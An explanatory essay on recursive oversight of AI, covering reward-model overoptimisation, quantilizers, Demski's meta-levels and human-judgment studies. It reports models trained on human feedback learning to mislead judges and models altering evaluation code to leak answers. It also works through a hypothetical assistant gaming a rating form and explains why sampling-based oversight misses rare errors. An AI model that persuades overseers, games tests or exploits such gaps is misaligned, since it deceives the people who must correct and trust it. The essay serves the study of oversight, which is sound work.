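# How reliable human feedback is at successive levels of recursive oversight

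## What does it mean to judge a learner at several levels?

Recursive oversight is a family of proposals for training AI systems on human judgment when the work is too large or too difficult for people to check directly. In ordinary training on human feedback, people judge which of a system's outputs are better. Recursive schemes add further judgments to that one. In some, people judge a system's plans, then the range of plans the system draws from, then the method that picked the range. In others, people continue to judge plans, with help from AI systems that learned from earlier human judgments. All of these schemes need people to be right often enough at every step, but someone who can tell a good plan from a bad one may not be able to tell a good method of generating plans from a bad one.

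The *learner* is the system being trained. A *plan* is any course of action the learner proposes, even just an answer to a question. The *judge* is the person, with or without AI help, whose verdicts are used to train the learner or to choose among its plans.

### How a verdict becomes a score

People are too slow and expensive to score everything a learner produces, so developers collect comparisons, in which a judge sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to fit a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a response and returns a number, which is higher for the kind of response people preferred. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the standard formula linking scores to choices, in which the chance that a judge prefers one response to another is 1/(1 + e^(−g)),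 where g is the first response's true score minus the second's, measured in units of the judge's noise. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of one unit gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. The learner then trains to raise the reward model's number, so human judgment reaches it only indirectly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A reward model is one kind of *value function*, a rule that assigns a score to each plan. Any value function only approximates what people want, and optimising hard against it exploits the errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human labellers, had it label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models to predict the labels. They then optimised against the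 small models and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true one. It rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. They called this *overoptimisation*, an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The simplest method Gao and colleagues tried was best-of-n sampling, where the learner writes n responses and the small reward model picks one. The true gain followed the curve d(a − bd). The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected responses have moved from the learner's original distribution. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and falls back to zero at twice that distance, beyond which the optimised learner does worse than the original. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using values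 of n up to 1,000, and it still fit at n = 60,000.

Collecting more human comparisons delays the decline, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developers allow. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the best achievable gain by about 41%. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fit this law closely. Both sets of experiments used a model in place of human judges, so the results isolate the effect of having too little data. They don't capture any faults that human judges share, which more data would only reproduce.

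*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a learner chooses among three answers to a prompt. The first two each have probability 0.49, and the third has probability 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature that is strong in the third answer, and it scores the answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common answers correctly, but a learner that maximises the score always gives the third answer, and mean acceptability drops from 0.74 to 0.40.

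### Optimising less: the quantilizer

The search for the top score causes the trouble in that example. Without it, the learner gives the bad answer once in fifty times. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a general version of this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed objective defined over outcomes brings about catastrophe, unless the designer supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour under the same conditions is safe. In one of their examples, a coding agent at an electricity company that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone bring down the grid. They also show that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

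In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit optimisation. Her *quantilizer* starts from a *safe distribution*, which is a set of plans, each with a probability, that people already trust on the whole. These might be the plans a competent human would propose, weighted by how likely the human is to propose each one. The quantilizer ranks the plans by the value function, keeps the best-scoring fraction q, and picks one of those at random. With q = 1 it imitates the safe distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches an ordinary maximiser.

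Suppose catastrophic plans have total probability at most c in the safe distribution. The plans that survive the cut have probabilities adding up to q, so the quantilizer divides each of them by q to make them add up to 1. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely, which guarantees that the catastrophic plans together now have probability at most c/q. The worst case is that every catastrophic plan scores well enough to survive. The bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are catastrophic. It also applies to milder harms. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's result, states that sampling from the top 10% does at most ten times as much expected harm as following the safe distribution, and sampling from the top 1% at most a hundred times as much.

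Applied to the three answers above, with the third counted as the catastrophe (so c = 0.02), a quantilizer gives these results:

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of the third answer | Mean acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.51 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

Because the bad answer has the top score, the risk equals c/q in every row. Moderate optimisation does better than either extreme, but the mean reward rises with each row down the table, so an operator who watched only the score would keep lowering q until the bad answer was certain.

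Taylor also proved that no other method does better under the same guarantee. The limit must hold even if all the hidden costs lie on a single plan, so no plan may become more than 1/q times as likely. The best method within that constraint makes the top-scoring plans the full 1/q times as likely.

The guarantee covers only one decision at a time. Keeping the top eighth on each of two decisions can make a particular pair of choices 64 times as likely as before, which matters if the harm comes from the combination. According to Ryan Carey's 2019 post *when to use quantilization*, the guarantee also depends on what the value function has missed. If the missing part can only make plans worse, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee available. If it can make them enormously better or worse, only plain imitation guarantees any minimum result, because a quantilizer may discard the plans with hidden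 benefits and keep those with hidden harms. Carey thinks the harsher assumption fits fully general, autonomous tasks.

### Demski's levels

Everything above assumes that the safe distribution and the number c are given, but in practice someone has to supply them. In 2018 Abram Demski, also a MIRI researcher, asked whether a system could learn the safe distribution from people, in the third post of a series on "stable pointers to value".

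The earlier posts compared ways of connecting a learner to human judgment. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a standard reinforcement learner as predicting the reward it will get, which gives it an incentive to tamper with whatever delivers the reward. An "observation-utility" agent scores future plans with its current value function, which removes that incentive. But a wrong value function stays wrong, and each further repair Demski considered changed the problem without removing it. The third post grew out of a conversation with Lawrence Chan about a more general move, "going meta", in which the system learns the values that people cannot write down and, if they cannot say how to learn values, learns that too from human examples.

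For the quantilizer, going meta runs into an immediate difficulty. To learn a safe distribution, a system has to search through candidate distributions for one that fits people's feedback. That search is itself optimisation against an imperfect score, so it can overoptimise as well. Demski's answer was to quantilize the search. But this requires a safe distribution over distributions, which the system must also learn, and so on upwards. (He later worked this into a full design, the recursive quantilizer, in which all the levels share one learner.) The result is a ladder of things for people to judge:

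- At the *object level*, plans for achieving a high score.
- At the first *meta-level*, distributions that contain only plans the value function scores correctly.
- At the second meta-level, distributions that contain only distributions over plans which the learning method one level down would evaluate correctly.

For example, a company might have an assistant that plans a year's hiring. Its value function scores each plan on cost, how long posts stay empty, and the performance ratings it predicts for the new staff. At the object level, the head of personnel reads one plan, which is to advertise eight engineering jobs in March, ask every candidate the same questions, and pay the market median. She decides whether the plan is any good, which is an ordinary part of her work.

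At the first meta-level, she judges the whole set of plans the assistant might propose, along with their probabilities. She now asks whether the value function scores all of them correctly, rather than whether the plans are good. A dull plan with a low score is harmless because the low score is right. But a plan that quietly screens out applicants likely to take parental leave scores too high, because it raises the predicted ratings and the value function has no term for breaking the law. If one plan in a thousand is like that and the assistant samples from the top 1%, the c/q bound allows up to a 10% chance of getting one.

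At the second meta-level she judges a collection of such sets. Some imitate the company's past hiring, some imitate what outside recruiters write, and some come from repeatedly rewriting the top-scoring plan. The company has a learning method that learns from her verdicts which sets are safe, and she has to say whether it would classify every set in the collection correctly. Suppose it has in effect learned that a set is safe when its plans read like normal personnel documents. It will then classify a set as safe even if the parental-leave rule is part of a bland formula for ranking CVs. To object, she has to predict how the method will fail on sets of plans that she has never read.

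When Demski introduced the idea, he called it "fairly hopeless" but wanted to see it tried. The problem that stood out most to him was that people would have a lot of trouble giving useful feedback at even slightly high meta-levels. To assess a distribution, he wrote, a person would have to look at typical and untypical members, be convinced that they were representative, and go through the code that generates them to check that it was not intelligently pursuing some other goal. He thought this would take a massive advance in the tools for seeing inside AI systems. He offered no measurements, and in 2018 there was little to measure. His worry is a plausible conjecture about human ability that an experiment could in principle show to be wrong.

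### Other things called levels

Testing the conjecture requires some care because oversight researchers also use the terms "levels", "rounds" and "recursion" for things other than Demski's ladder.

Each step up his ladder gives people a different kind of thing to judge, first a plan, then a distribution, then a collection of distributions. A round of assistance instead changes who judges. The head of personnel still reads a single hiring plan, but an AI system trained on her earlier verdicts now summarises it and points out risks, and her assisted verdicts train the next assistant. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, two well-known proposals for training systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided, both work in rounds like this, and ten rounds may pass without anyone judging a distribution.

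The *order* of a critique is the number of steps between it and the original work. A manager's complaint that a hiring timetable is too tight is a first-order critique, and a colleague's reply that the complaint overlooks the budget for contractors is a second-order one. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tests chains like this with people. It suggests that higher orders help because they move attention from details to general principles of evaluation, and because each critique gives the next reader a structure to work from. If this is right, people may find it easier to judge a critique of a critique than to judge the original work. That would be encouraging for oversight by critique, but it would have little bearing on Demski's worry, because the manager and the colleague are still arguing about one plan that both can read, and neither has to consider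 the thousands of other plans the assistant might have proposed.

Schemes can combine all three. For example, a person could judge a distribution over plans by reading critiques of critiques, with help from an assistant from the fifth round. Experimenters would have to vary each of the three separately to tell which made the verdicts better or worse.

### What counts as reliable

"Reliable" needs similar care, since a judge can be reliable in one respect and hopeless in another.

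The most obvious sense of reliability is *accuracy*, meaning agreement with a truth that can be established without asking the judge. At the object level, exam questions with an answer key and programming problems with automatic tests provide such a truth. At the first meta-level, the truth is whether the value function scores every plan in a distribution correctly, which few experimenters can know. The required accuracy is also high. A company that wants the top 1% of plans and will accept a 1% risk needs a distribution in which c, the rate of catastrophes, is at most one in 10,000. If the judge wrongly approves a distribution with one catastrophe in every 1,000 plans, the bound on the risk rises from 1% to 10%, yet a sample of 100 plans from either distribution would most likely contain no catastrophe.

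*Consistency* is easier to measure because researchers can ask people the same question twice without knowing the right answer. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons between pairs of AI responses after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, though with such a small sample the figure could easily be ten points too high or too low. Taken at face value, it is what one would expect from people who have a settled preference and report it correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers used only the strong ones to test their models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also reports inconsistent judgments, in two widely used datasets of human scores. The researchers looked for pairs of very similar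 items scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. The inconsistencies were systematic, and the researchers conclude that a nontrivial fraction of the collected signal may not reflect stable preferences.

An inconsistent judge cannot be very accurate, but a consistent judge can still make the same error every time. Consistent errors are more dangerous in training because a learner can find and exploit them. A judge therefore also needs *resistance to a learner trained to please*, which neither accuracy nor consistency captures. In the example of the three answers, the reward model correctly ranks 92% of random pairs of different answers from the original learner. But after the learner is trained to maximise the reward, it always gives the answer the reward model scores highest, which is the worst of the three.

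*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes how to measure resistance in people. Expert judges assessed a language model's outputs from before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers, reading comprehension and programming. The researchers recorded how often the model was right, how often the judges thought it was right, how often the judges were mistaken, and how often they accepted a wrong answer. They calculated the last figure using only questions that both versions got wrong, so that any change would reflect how persuasive the answers were and not how many were correct. On both tasks, approval rose faster than correctness and judges accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, which means the model had become better at convincing people without becoming correspondingly better at the task.

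Those judges assessed single answers and could see both the question and the answer. On Demski's ladder, the learner would also propose distributions and train on people's approval of them. The head of personnel would then review sets of hiring plans that a system had selected partly for looking safe to her.

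## How well can people judge a single plan?

People review a set of plans mostly by reading individual plans from it, so mistakes about single plans carry over to every level above. Judging a plan is usually harder than judging an answer, because the judge has to predict what would happen if someone carried it out. To measure how well people do this, researchers need plans that one person judged and another later carried out. Such studies are expensive, and there are few good ones.

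### Research ideas before and after the work

The most thorough of them, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), concerns research ideas. It builds on an earlier experiment in which experts scored short research proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. All the proposals were for new ways of prompting language models and were meant to take less than three months. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one proposal, assigned at random within topics they had chosen. Human experts had written 19 of these proposals, and an agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers could change experimental details such as the dataset, but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up their results as short papers. Then 58 expert reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from,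 scored the papers and code on a form much like the original one. Each project got four or five reviews.

These are the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

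The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone tried them, and lower on all four afterwards. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on every measure, but it is less certain that the human ideas ended up better. If each idea counts as one data point, none of the final differences between human and AI ideas is statistically significant. Several become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent. It is safer to conclude only that the AI ideas' apparent advantage disappeared once someone tried them.

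For oversight, it matters more whether the individual ideas that scored well beforehand were the ones that turned out well, and mostly they were not. The correlation between predicted and final effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas, where 1 would be perfect foresight and 0 none. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was −0.32. These figures are imprecise because there were so few ideas, and the final scores are themselves noisy opinions, which pushes any correlation towards zero. Even so, the figures give little evidence that people could predict which ideas would turn out well.

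The changes people made to the ideas while carrying them out did not cause the drop. They made about three changes per idea, all to experimental details. Six AI proposals included evaluations by human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money, but the result holds without those six.

A better explanation is that the first reviewers often assumed that a method would work and scored how good it would be in that case, without judging how likely that was. One reviewer called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and said that a successful version would deserve acceptance at any conference. Reviewers who saw the results noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, unsuitable metrics and heavy computing requirements. A more careful reading of the proposal could have revealed some of these faults. The AI ideas also lost a full point for novelty, even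 though an experiment can't make an idea less new. Either the later reviewers read more carefully or disappointing results lowered their other scores.

### Choosing between two ideas

Picking the better of two ideas is a cleaner test than scoring one out of ten. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and removed the results from the descriptions. The winner of each pair was the method that did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. They then recruited 25 researchers in natural-language processing, five for each of five topics, to predict the winners of 45 pairs. Most of the researchers had published on their topic, and each prediction took about nine minutes.

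The majority verdict of the five experts was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). The best expert on each topic reached 60.0%, but the researchers picked those experts using the same 45 pairs, so some of their lead is luck. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins. Their judgments therefore reflected very little shared information, right or wrong. Mathematical complexity did sway them, though, and it often misled them on pairs where the more mathematical method was worse.

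With 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 63%, and the researchers had deliberately picked a difficult subset. The result is therefore compatible with modest skill but not high skill. The outcomes were not pure chance, because a language model that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a paper search got 64.4% right on the experts' pairs and 77% on the full test set of 1,585. Models of the time without that training did no better than guessing.

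Models have since improved. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model to predict which of two methods would score higher on a particular benchmark. It was right 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5 without that training. By October 2026, general models had useful intuition without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five of them how much each of 269 ideas would change the score of a machine-learning program. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of ideas, and its predictions explained about half the variance in the results. (The mix included ideas that models had written to make the score worse, which may have made the direction easier to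 guess.)

Bansal and colleagues also give a rule for how much forecasts help in choosing among many ideas. If forecasts and results both follow bell curves, the idea with the best forecast achieves, on average, a share of the available gain equal to the correlation between forecasts and results. The available gain is how much better the best idea is than the average one. Opus 5.5's correlation is about 0.7, so its top pick achieves about 70% of the gain. If we apply the rule to the correlations for effectiveness that Si and colleagues found, the reviewers' favourite would achieve 17% of the gain among AI ideas and 2% among human ideas.

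Experts do better when they can run experiments and learn from them, but models may have overtaken them there as well. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), 24 experts and 20 models designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and then ignored any single improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

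People seem to be much better at predicting their colleagues' opinions of a paper than at predicting experimental results. For *IdeaReward* (2026), two people who had never seen the finished papers compared anonymous summaries of two or four research ideas at a time and picked the best, settling disagreements by discussion. Their choice matched the paper with the best conference decision or the most citations in 84.5% of 200 groups. Conference decisions and citations reflect what other researchers thought of a paper, so a judge with typical tastes can predict them without knowing whether the method works. Wen and colleagues used benchmark results, which don't depend on taste. The two studies also chose their ideas differently, so the comparison is loose.

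### Approving an agent's plan

People might judge plans for everyday tasks better than research plans, because research is unusually unpredictable. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested 248 people recruited online. An AI agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six tasks, then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent while it worked, some could do both, and some neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome.

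The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and gave three of the six less than full marks. For the 63 participants who could only watch, the results were:

| Task | Plan rating | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs that ended correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
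| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. A tutorial had explained this rule, yet 89% of these participants trusted the plan. Overall, the 127 participants who saw the plans but could not edit them trusted 87% of the sound plans and 87% of the flawed ones, so their approval did not help distinguish the two.

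He and colleagues measured participants' trust against the researchers' own ratings, which is a little harsh because the credit card plan was flawed but usually worked, so trusting it was reasonable. But participants' trust was also misplaced when measured against outcomes, because they trusted the trip plan, which almost always failed. The plan itself was fine, but the agent then chose an itinerary that broke the user's conditions.

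Letting participants edit the plans helped in one case. It raised the currency plan's average rating from 2.0 to about 2.35, and its success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But it made all three sound plans worse. The alarm task, for example, succeeded in 89% to 95% of runs when nobody could edit the plan, and in 75% to 82% when people could. Correcting the agent during the work was more useful, at least for the trip, where it raised the success rate from about 5% to a little over 20%.

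Approving a plan also leaves a lot undecided. In 235 of the 717 cases where the agent started from a top-rated plan, the outcome was still wrong. In about half of those 235, the agent chose the right action but filled in a wrong detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out more generally that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level command.

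The agent in this study ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long obsolete, and current agents would not make the same mistakes on these tasks. But people still miss agents' errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes left a defect that caused no error message. People were often highly confident while missing the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the problem, and others misread the evidence they had. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and argues for supervising agents while they work. The results for the trip to Japan support that argument, although most participants who could intervene still ended up with the wrong itinerary.

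### When the learner trains on the verdicts

None of the systems in these studies had been trained to win over the particular judges who evaluated their plans. Training a system on judges' verdicts makes those verdicts less reliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, approval rose faster than correctness, as described earlier. In a further experiment that helps identify the cause, the researchers retrained the model with a perfect reward instead of one based on human preferences, so that it scored only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test.

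This time correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading task, the model no longer gained anything from explaining itself well, and many people answered that they were unsure. So the model learned to persuade because the reward favored it, not because reinforcement learning by itself teaches persuasion. The experiment also shows a less discussed error in the opposite direction, in which the model improved and its judges barely noticed.

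If judges are this easy to mislead, developers could reward experimental results instead of judges' opinions. After their study of 43 research ideas, Si, Yang and colleagues took this approach in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026). Their system turns a language model's research ideas into code, runs the experiments, and returns the scores to guide the next ideas. One test sought better ways to train a small model to solve mathematics problems. Within ten rounds, the best idea raised the small model's accuracy to 69.4%, from 48.0% under the standard method. It removed two components from that method and tuned the rest, so experts who favor mathematical complexity might well have passed it over.

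Rewarding results has its own problems. In a second test, on next-word prediction, the language models several times changed the code so that it leaked the words to be predicted, and the researchers had to rewrite the evaluation to prevent this. When they trained a model on the results with reinforcement learning, its average idea improved but its best idea did not, because it settled on a few simple proposals that were easy to carry out. More fundamentally, this approach only works for plans that are safe to try, so it can't be used to find out whether a plan would be catastrophic.

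### Rewarding steps by forecast

*Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA, is meant to keep the learner from exploiting results without making it useless at long tasks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step is credited with its own reward and all the rewards that follow. The learner maximises r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount slightly below 1. It can therefore learn that an odd first step leads to high reward much later, even if no person understands why. This is how *multi-step reward hacking* arises, in which a learner uses one step to set up a false success at a later one.

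*MONA* (2025) removes the later rewards from the sum. The learner chooses each step to maximise rᴵ + rᴬ, where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the step has improved future prospects. The learner is called "myopic" because it gains nothing from what happens later, and the approval is called "non-myopic" because the overseer looks ahead.

Take the hiring assistant from the previous section, and suppose it is choosing how to begin the year. None of its options earns any immediate reward. Their later effects, with invented numbers, are:

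| First step | Measured result after a year | Head of personnel's forecast | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every candidate the same questions | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rewrite the form on which managers rate new staff | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Replace interviews with a paid trial week | 8 | 3 | 8 |

A learner trained with ordinary reinforcement learning picks the new rating form because staff get excellent ratings on it. A learner trained with MONA picks the standard questions, because the head of personnel sees no reason to change the form and gives that step little approval, and the inflated ratings a year later don't count in favour of the change. According to *MONA*, the learner has no reason to pursue a goal by opaque means, since they would bring it no extra approval and would probably leave it worse off.

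But the trial week was the best option, and MONA misses it for the same reason it avoids the rating form: the head of personnel didn't foresee the result. The method replaces the learner's foresight with hers, so the learner can be only as far-sighted as she is. The rule from Bansal and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the loss. If her forecasts have a correlation of 0.7 with true value, MONA gets about 70% of the gain available at each step. If they are as poor as the forecasts in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, it does little better than choosing among the learner's proposals at random. Studying past results could improve her forecasts, but only if she understood what caused those results. If she just approved whatever had come before high ratings, she would approve the new form.

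MONA also does not prevent *single-step* hacking. The learner still benefits from making the current step look better to the overseer than it is, and optimising hard against her approval can still lead to overoptimisation. The argument for MONA is that this problem is easier to deal with, because the overseer has to judge one step rather than detect a scheme spread over twenty. That is plausible, but most participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* missed the faulty step even though their plans were short and the step was clearly visible.

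### What makes a plan easier to judge

Length makes errors easier to overlook. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they checked its work in the usual long list of steps. With a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. Shortening a plan isn't an obvious fix, because a summary hides the kind of detail that spoiled many top-rated plans in He and colleagues' study. Assistants that point out flaws may work better.

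Expertise helps people judge which results they can predict more than it helps them make the predictions. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in physics, chemistry and biology to predict the results of recent experiments in their own subfields, and to rate how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. The specialists were right only about 20% of the time overall, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The language models in the study had similar overall accuracy, from 14% to 26%, but their own ratings were almost unrelated to whether they were right. The models were, however, more accurate on questions that the specialists considered feasible.

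This helps oversight, because a judge who knows her limits can decline to give a verdict, and developers can train only on the verdicts she gives. But she would decline often, because the average could be as low as 20% only if no more than about a fifth of the questions were in the category where specialists were right 80% of the time. Familiarity with AI does not replace this expertise. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at telling whether the agent had carried out its task correctly.

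Judges are probably helped most by the parts of a plan that they can check before it is finished. For example, a head of personnel can find out in an afternoon whether a hiring plan pays the market median, but she has to hire some engineers to learn whether its interview questions pick good ones. The evidence that such checks help is indirect. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, even though it built its own tests. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. People also have to choose the right check, which many participants in *Looks Fine to Me* failed to do.

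## How can a person judge a whole distribution over plans?

Demski thought a judge of distributions would have to check the code and look at a representative sample of plans. Checking the code needs better tools. Sampling seems more practical, because the judge reviews one plan at a time and a computer can draw the plans at random. A random sample is representative as long as the learner proposes the same plans under review as it does in use. The problem is that the judge has to read so many plans.

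### How large a sample has to be

Suppose a fraction c of the plans in a distribution are catastrophic. The chance that none of n independent draws is catastrophic is (1 − c)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−cn) when c is small. A judge who finds no catastrophic plans in n draws can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of c that would make this chance less than 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, she can conclude that c is at most about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. A hundred draws without a catastrophic plan limit the rate to about 3%, and a thousand limit it to about 0.3%.

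Suppose the company with the hiring assistant wants the top 1% of plans and will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per decision. The risk can be as high as c/q, so c must be at most 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, the head of personnel would have to review 300,000 plans and find no bad ones to establish this. Experts in the study by Wen and colleagues took nine minutes to compare two research methods. At nine minutes per plan, the review would take 45,000 hours, or more than 22 years of full-time work.

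Even then, a distribution that only just meets the standard will probably fail. If c is exactly 1 in 100,000, the sample has only a 5% chance of containing no bad plans. If c is 1 in a million, ten times better than required, the chance is 74%. If she finds a bad plan and has the developers remove that kind of plan, she needs a fresh sample to test the new distribution.

A faster test uses the value function to screen plans before she reads them. With no human effort, a computer can draw 300,000 plans, score them, and discard all but the top 1%, leaving her 3,000 to read. These are the only plans the quantilizer could choose. If all 3,000 are harmless, the rule of three directly limits the risk to 1 in 1,000, after about eleven weeks of reading. But the result holds only for that value function and that value of q, whereas the c/q bound holds for any value function. Whenever the assistant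 learns more about what the company wants, the top 1% changes and she has to start again. The top plans are also the most likely to contain flaws that the value function scores as merits, and she may mistake them for merits too.

### Errors that never enter the count

All of this assumes that she judges every plan correctly. If she catches only a fraction s of the bad plans, a clean sample limits only the rate of bad plans she would catch, so the bound on c weakens from 3/n to 3/(sn). A judge who catches half of them needs 600,000 draws instead of 300,000. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* who could not edit the plans distrusted only 13% of the flawed ones, and a judge with that detection rate would need about 2.3 million draws. They also distrusted 13% of the sound plans. A judge who did the same would raise about 39,000 false alarms on 300,000 flawless plans, so a sample that size would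 almost never come out clean.

More draws or a second reader can make up for occasional lapses, but not for a kind of error that the judge doesn't recognise, because s is then zero for that kind and the bound disappears. Suppose one plan in 1,000 uses a pay formula that is illegal under a rule the head of personnel has never heard of. She approves every such plan she reads, so her sample looks equally clean whether the formula appears in no plans, one in 1,000 or one in ten. If the value function also learned from her verdicts, they would not have trained it to score these plans lower. In the worst case, all of these plans reach the top 1%, and the assistant proposes an illegal plan in one of every ten decisions.

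### One level higher

At the second meta-level, each draw is a whole distribution. To judge whether the company's learning method classifies distributions correctly, the head of personnel must first find out for herself whether each one is safe. To show that the method is wrong about at most 1% of distributions, she needs to see it classify 300 of them without a mistake. Each distribution needs its own sample of 300,000 plans, so she must review 90 million plans, which would take about 6,750 years of full-time work. If she holds the distributions to the same standard as the plans, she needs 300,000 distributions and 90 billion plans.

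Her own test would also be too noisy to detect a 1% error rate in the learning method. A distribution that is ten times safer than required still yields at least one bad plan in 300,000 draws 26% of the time. If she treats one bad plan as a failure, she will wrongly reject about a quarter of such distributions, and will count the learning method as mistaken whenever it correctly accepts one that she rejected. Larger samples would fix this, but she would have to read even more plans.

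These figures apply to brute-force sampling with no other knowledge of the distributions. They support Demski's conjecture that people would need much better tools even at slightly high meta-levels, and they don't depend on any weakness in human judgment.

### What people conclude from samples

When people can choose how much to sample, they stop far too early. In 2004, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles (*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*). Half read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one to play for money. This second group made a median of 15 presses per pair.

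In one problem, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Only 36% of those who had read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled. Much of the difference came from what the samplers happened to see. Across all six problems, 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true probability. This is normal for small samples. If 1,000 people each make 20 draws and the event has a 10% chance, about 392 will see it once or never, and about 323 will see it three times or more.

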